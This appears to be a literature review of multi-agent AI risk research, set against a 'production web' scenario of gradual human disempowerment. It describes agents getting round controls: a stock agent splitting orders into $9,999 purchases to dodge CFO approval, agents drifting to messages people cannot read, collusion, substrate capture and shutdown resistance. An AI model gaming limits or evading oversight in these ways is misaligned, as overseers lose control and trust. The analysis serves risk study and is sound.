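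Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* because companies were beginning to run several AI agents at once and had little guidance on what could go wrong. The paper covers groups of agents that a single organisation configures and controls. It explicitly excludes open markets of agents, which it leaves for later work.

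Reid and colleagues identify six failure modes. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and others build on it. In an inter-agent communication failure, agents misread or lose information. Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on similar models share a blind spot. Conformity bias occurs when agents talk each other into a false consensus. Agents with a deficient theory of mind misjudge what the others know or intend. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents with different goals interfere with each other. For this last mode, Reid and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues on miscoordination, conflict and collusion, so all three failure modes in the Hammond report fit within it.

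The evidence consists of published experiments and invented business examples. Few companies had reported real failures by July 2025, and Reid and colleagues expected this to continue until a system failed "spectacularly and publicly". A year later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which was arguably such a failure. The slow versions of the production web would give no comparable warning for years.

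One of the invented examples has a similar structure to Critch's story. A retailer uses one agent to keep products in stock and another to minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays those orders. When the stock agent marks everything as critical, the cash agent requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, while the retailer loses its bulk discounts and profits.

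In the production web, too, each participant does well by its own measure while something larger suffers, in this case human control of the economy. The retailer's managers can see the loss in their accounts and change both targets, but no accounts measure the loss of human control, and nobody sets the targets of every company.

Reid and colleagues come close to describing step 6. They warn that workers who only supervise AI agents may forget how to do the work, and that companies may stop training experts once they automate junior jobs. An organisation could then become fully dependent on its AI system. They describe this as a loss of resilience over time and "not a failure mode of the system". That is reasonable for a single company, which can hire experts from elsewhere, but there may be no experts left to hire if every company has automated the same jobs.

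### When every task succeeds

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from traces, which are records of the messages agents exchanged and the actions they took. The latest version draws on 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. It contains 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misunderstandings between agents, and checks on the finished task. For example, an agent might disobey its instructions, repeat a step, lose part of the conversation or ignore what another agent told it.

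Labeled traces are stronger evidence than a literature review or an invented example, because readers can check each label against its trace. This evidence also depends on Cemri and colleagues' narrow definition of failure as not achieving the intended objectives of a task.

If an annotator received every trace from a steel company in the production web, the traces would show one agent finding a customer, another buying ore, a third booking a train and a fourth confirming that the steel arrived. The company achieves the objective of each task, so the annotator would have nothing to label. The same would be true of the construction company that bought the steel and the utility that powered the furnace, so people could run out of farmland without any task failing.

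Collecting more traces wouldn't solve this problem. A trace records a task and what the agents did about it, while the harm falls on people who set no task and took no part. The number of failures could even fall as the danger grows. If an order passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, only about 60% of orders go through without an error. At 99.9% per agent, about 99% do. A company could hardly do without its human staff in the first case, but it might in the second. The failures Cemri and colleagues catalogue therefore hinder steps 2 and 3, and engineers who fix them for good commercial reasons make the production web more feasible.

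The Gradient Institute's guidance has the same side effect, since a company that followed it would waste less and win more orders. Reid and colleagues warn that a high rate of task success can hide worrying dynamics if some agents achieve it by exploiting others. They also want organisations to consider harm to society, including gradual or irreversible damage. However, they ask organisations to assess each failure mode for this harm after someone has identified it, so an organisation whose agents show no failure would never start the assessment.

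*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy for agents that work for different principals and keep their own private information, whereas Cemri and colleagues' agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. Two of its failure modes, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in the earlier list. Some of the earlier modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't apply to agents working for different principals. Others change meaning because the annotator has to judge the result from a particular principal's point of view.

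This better fits companies that trade with each other. It could show, for example, that a purchasing agent never found a suitable human-run supplier. But judging each result against a principal still leaves out anyone who has no agent, so polluting a river wouldn't count as a failure if the buyer and seller were both satisfied. Sourbut and colleagues' measures of cooperation and control have the same gap.

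### Losing influence without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025, examines what happens to people's influence over society as AI replaces them. Its units of analysis are large systems, mainly the economy, culture and the state, which have served people partly because they needed people to work, think and take part. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need weakens with each replacement, and that a loss of influence in one system can speed up the loss in another.

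For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from citizens' income tax has a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. If the revenue comes from a few automated companies, the government has more reason to please the companies. This adds to the account of the race between countries in version 1c, because it explains why a government might care less about its own citizens after it wins.

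The whole production web could therefore count as an economic route to gradual disempowerment. Step 3 is central because people lose their importance to the companies as both workers and customers. Step 5 is part of the same process rather than a separate failure of information or stability. The argument also depends less on Critch's ending, since people could lose their influence permanently even if farmland, water and oxygen never ran out.

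This approach gives up precision about how the AI systems interact. It doesn't depend on whether two companies colluded or merely traded, and an experiment on pricing agents would neither confirm nor refute it. It is an argument about long-term social change, and it has no collection of traces or repeatable simulation behind it comparable to those behind the narrower taxonomies.

The two approaches share authors. Kulveit also co-authored Hammond and colleagues' February report, which cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a month earlier, in its brief passage on "loss of control". David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 sketch of a machine economy with Critch, co-authored *Gradual Disempowerment*. So the two approaches probably differ more in their choice of subject than in their view of the danger.

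### From one company to open networks

The Gradient Institute followed up in August 2026 with *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department. The framework no longer requires that one organisation control every agent. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs everything. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. Open environments have no central authority, and agents may not know whom they are dealing with.

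The production web moves between these tiers. In steps 1 to 3, the companies sign contracts and answer to courts, which is closest to federated governance. By step 5, the courts and auditors are no longer effective, and the web is more like an open environment. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation enters a tier by deciding to operate there. In Critch's story, the companies change tiers without deciding to, because the shared rules lose their force. A company that checked its tier at the beginning would therefore have the wrong classification a few years later.

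Three of the failure modes for open environments cover parts of the story that the 2025 version left out:

- Emergent collective agency matches Hammond and colleagues' emergent agency and describes the web's self-sufficiency in step 3.

- Substrate capture occurs when some agents gain outsized influence over the shared infrastructure and use it to strengthen their position. For example, capable agents might earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable. This helps explain how the leading companies in steps 2 and 6 could become so hard to displace.

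- Legibility collapse means that agents' messages drift towards formats that people can't read. This can happen simply because the new formats are more efficient, and Reid and colleagues warn that the resulting loss of oversight can be gradual and silent.

Legibility collapse is a better model of step 5 than the flash crash because it doesn't require anyone to attack the auditors or cause a panic. The auditors in version 1a similarly lose their paper trail as a by-product of faster payments.

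There are early signs of some of these conditions. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on software tools that agents can find and use through a common protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents increasingly rely on tools that other agents wrote, as companies in the production web do when one company's software upgrades another's. But the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected their agents deliberately, even when they had several. A web of companies whose agents run entire supply chains was still far from current practice.

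The framework also lists who could act on each failure. For emergent collective agency and substrate capture, a single organisation can do little more than treat outside agents as untrusted and limit its own exposure. For legibility collapse, it can also require its agents to attach justifications that people can read, although these may not match the agents' actual reasoning. Even where an organisation can act alone, competition may discourage it. Reid and colleagues recommend human review of important transactions but note that it reduces speed and scale. A company that does this while its rivals do not is in the position of the slow firms in step 2.

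One subject that Reid and colleagues exclude from their framework is close to a summary of the production web. They write that agents may gradually replace human judgement through handovers that each look reasonable and remain well controlled, but together lead to gradual human disempowerment, for which they cite Kulveit and colleagues. Fully automated systems may outcompete those that involve people because they are faster and more efficient. Market forces do little to stop this, because companies take little account of losses such as the dignity of work or people's power to direct their own lives.

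The taxonomy excludes these effects because they don't result from any single attributable failure. That is a sensible limit for a framework that matches failures with controls, but it puts the combination of steps 1, 2 and 5 outside the taxonomy's scope, even though it has headings for emergent goals and lost oversight.

### What reached policy and testing in 2026

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries, is much more widely read than any of these taxonomies. Bengio and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it greatly expands the coverage of AI agents and concludes that their failures are especially risky because people have fewer chances to intervene. It also finds that interactions between agents add risks.

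These findings cover part of steps 5 and 6, where people can no longer correct what the companies do, but the reason is different. An agent that makes a mistake in seconds leaves its operator no time to react. In the slow versions of the production web, people have years to intervene, but cheap goods give them little reason to.

Researchers who design safety tests have used Hammond and colleagues' risk factors more directly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour against ten risk categories. Its multi-agent category cites the seven risk factors, then lists collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, coordination failures and harmful behaviour that no individual agent's designer intended. The last of these could include step 3.

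Step 5 is closer to another category, autonomy and control, which includes agents that work in ways their supervisors can't follow. The category also covers agents that resist being shut down, but Li and colleagues mean agents that act to keep themselves running, which doesn't seem to describe step 6. In version 1c, governments face a civil war because too many people depend on the companies, and they would face one even if every program obeyed an order to stop.

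According to Li and colleagues, most of the benchmarks use isolated, constrained test environments, and the number of risks they cover often overstates how deeply they test each one. Testing for a production-web failure would require a long test and a realistic economy, so these benchmarks provide little evidence for or against it.

Their results may also be hard to generalise. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical), which gave no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models consistently. The benchmarks covered misuse, hidden malicious instructions and misaligned goals, not multi-agent risks. Still, if tests of single agents disagree this much, a company that used one benchmark to choose the "safest" management software might have chosen differently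 with another.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' report, has meanwhile turned to governance. In early 2026 it held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The seminar announcement *When AI Agents Meet* puts the attendance at 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, dated 2 September 2026, summarises the resulting proposals under five headings:

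- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models, so that someone can be held accountable.
- Evaluate: test agents with other systems for risks such as conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the AI systems.
- Report: find and report incidents before they become wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and public procurement to reward responsible behaviour.

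The evaluation proposal keeps two of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes, conflict and collusion. The monitoring proposal suits fast problems such as version 1d or a market crash. Agent IDs could restore some of the records that auditors lose in step 5. An incident reporting system would be less useful in the early steps, because a company that replaces its last human manager has no incident to report.

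The proposal on incentives is most relevant to step 2, since it could change which firms prosper. If an insurer charged more to cover companies without human managers, automation would give those companies a smaller advantage. The insurer would do this only if it expected them to cause losses that someone could claim for. In Critch's story the courts find no such loss, so for most of the plot a fully automated company might look very safe to insure.
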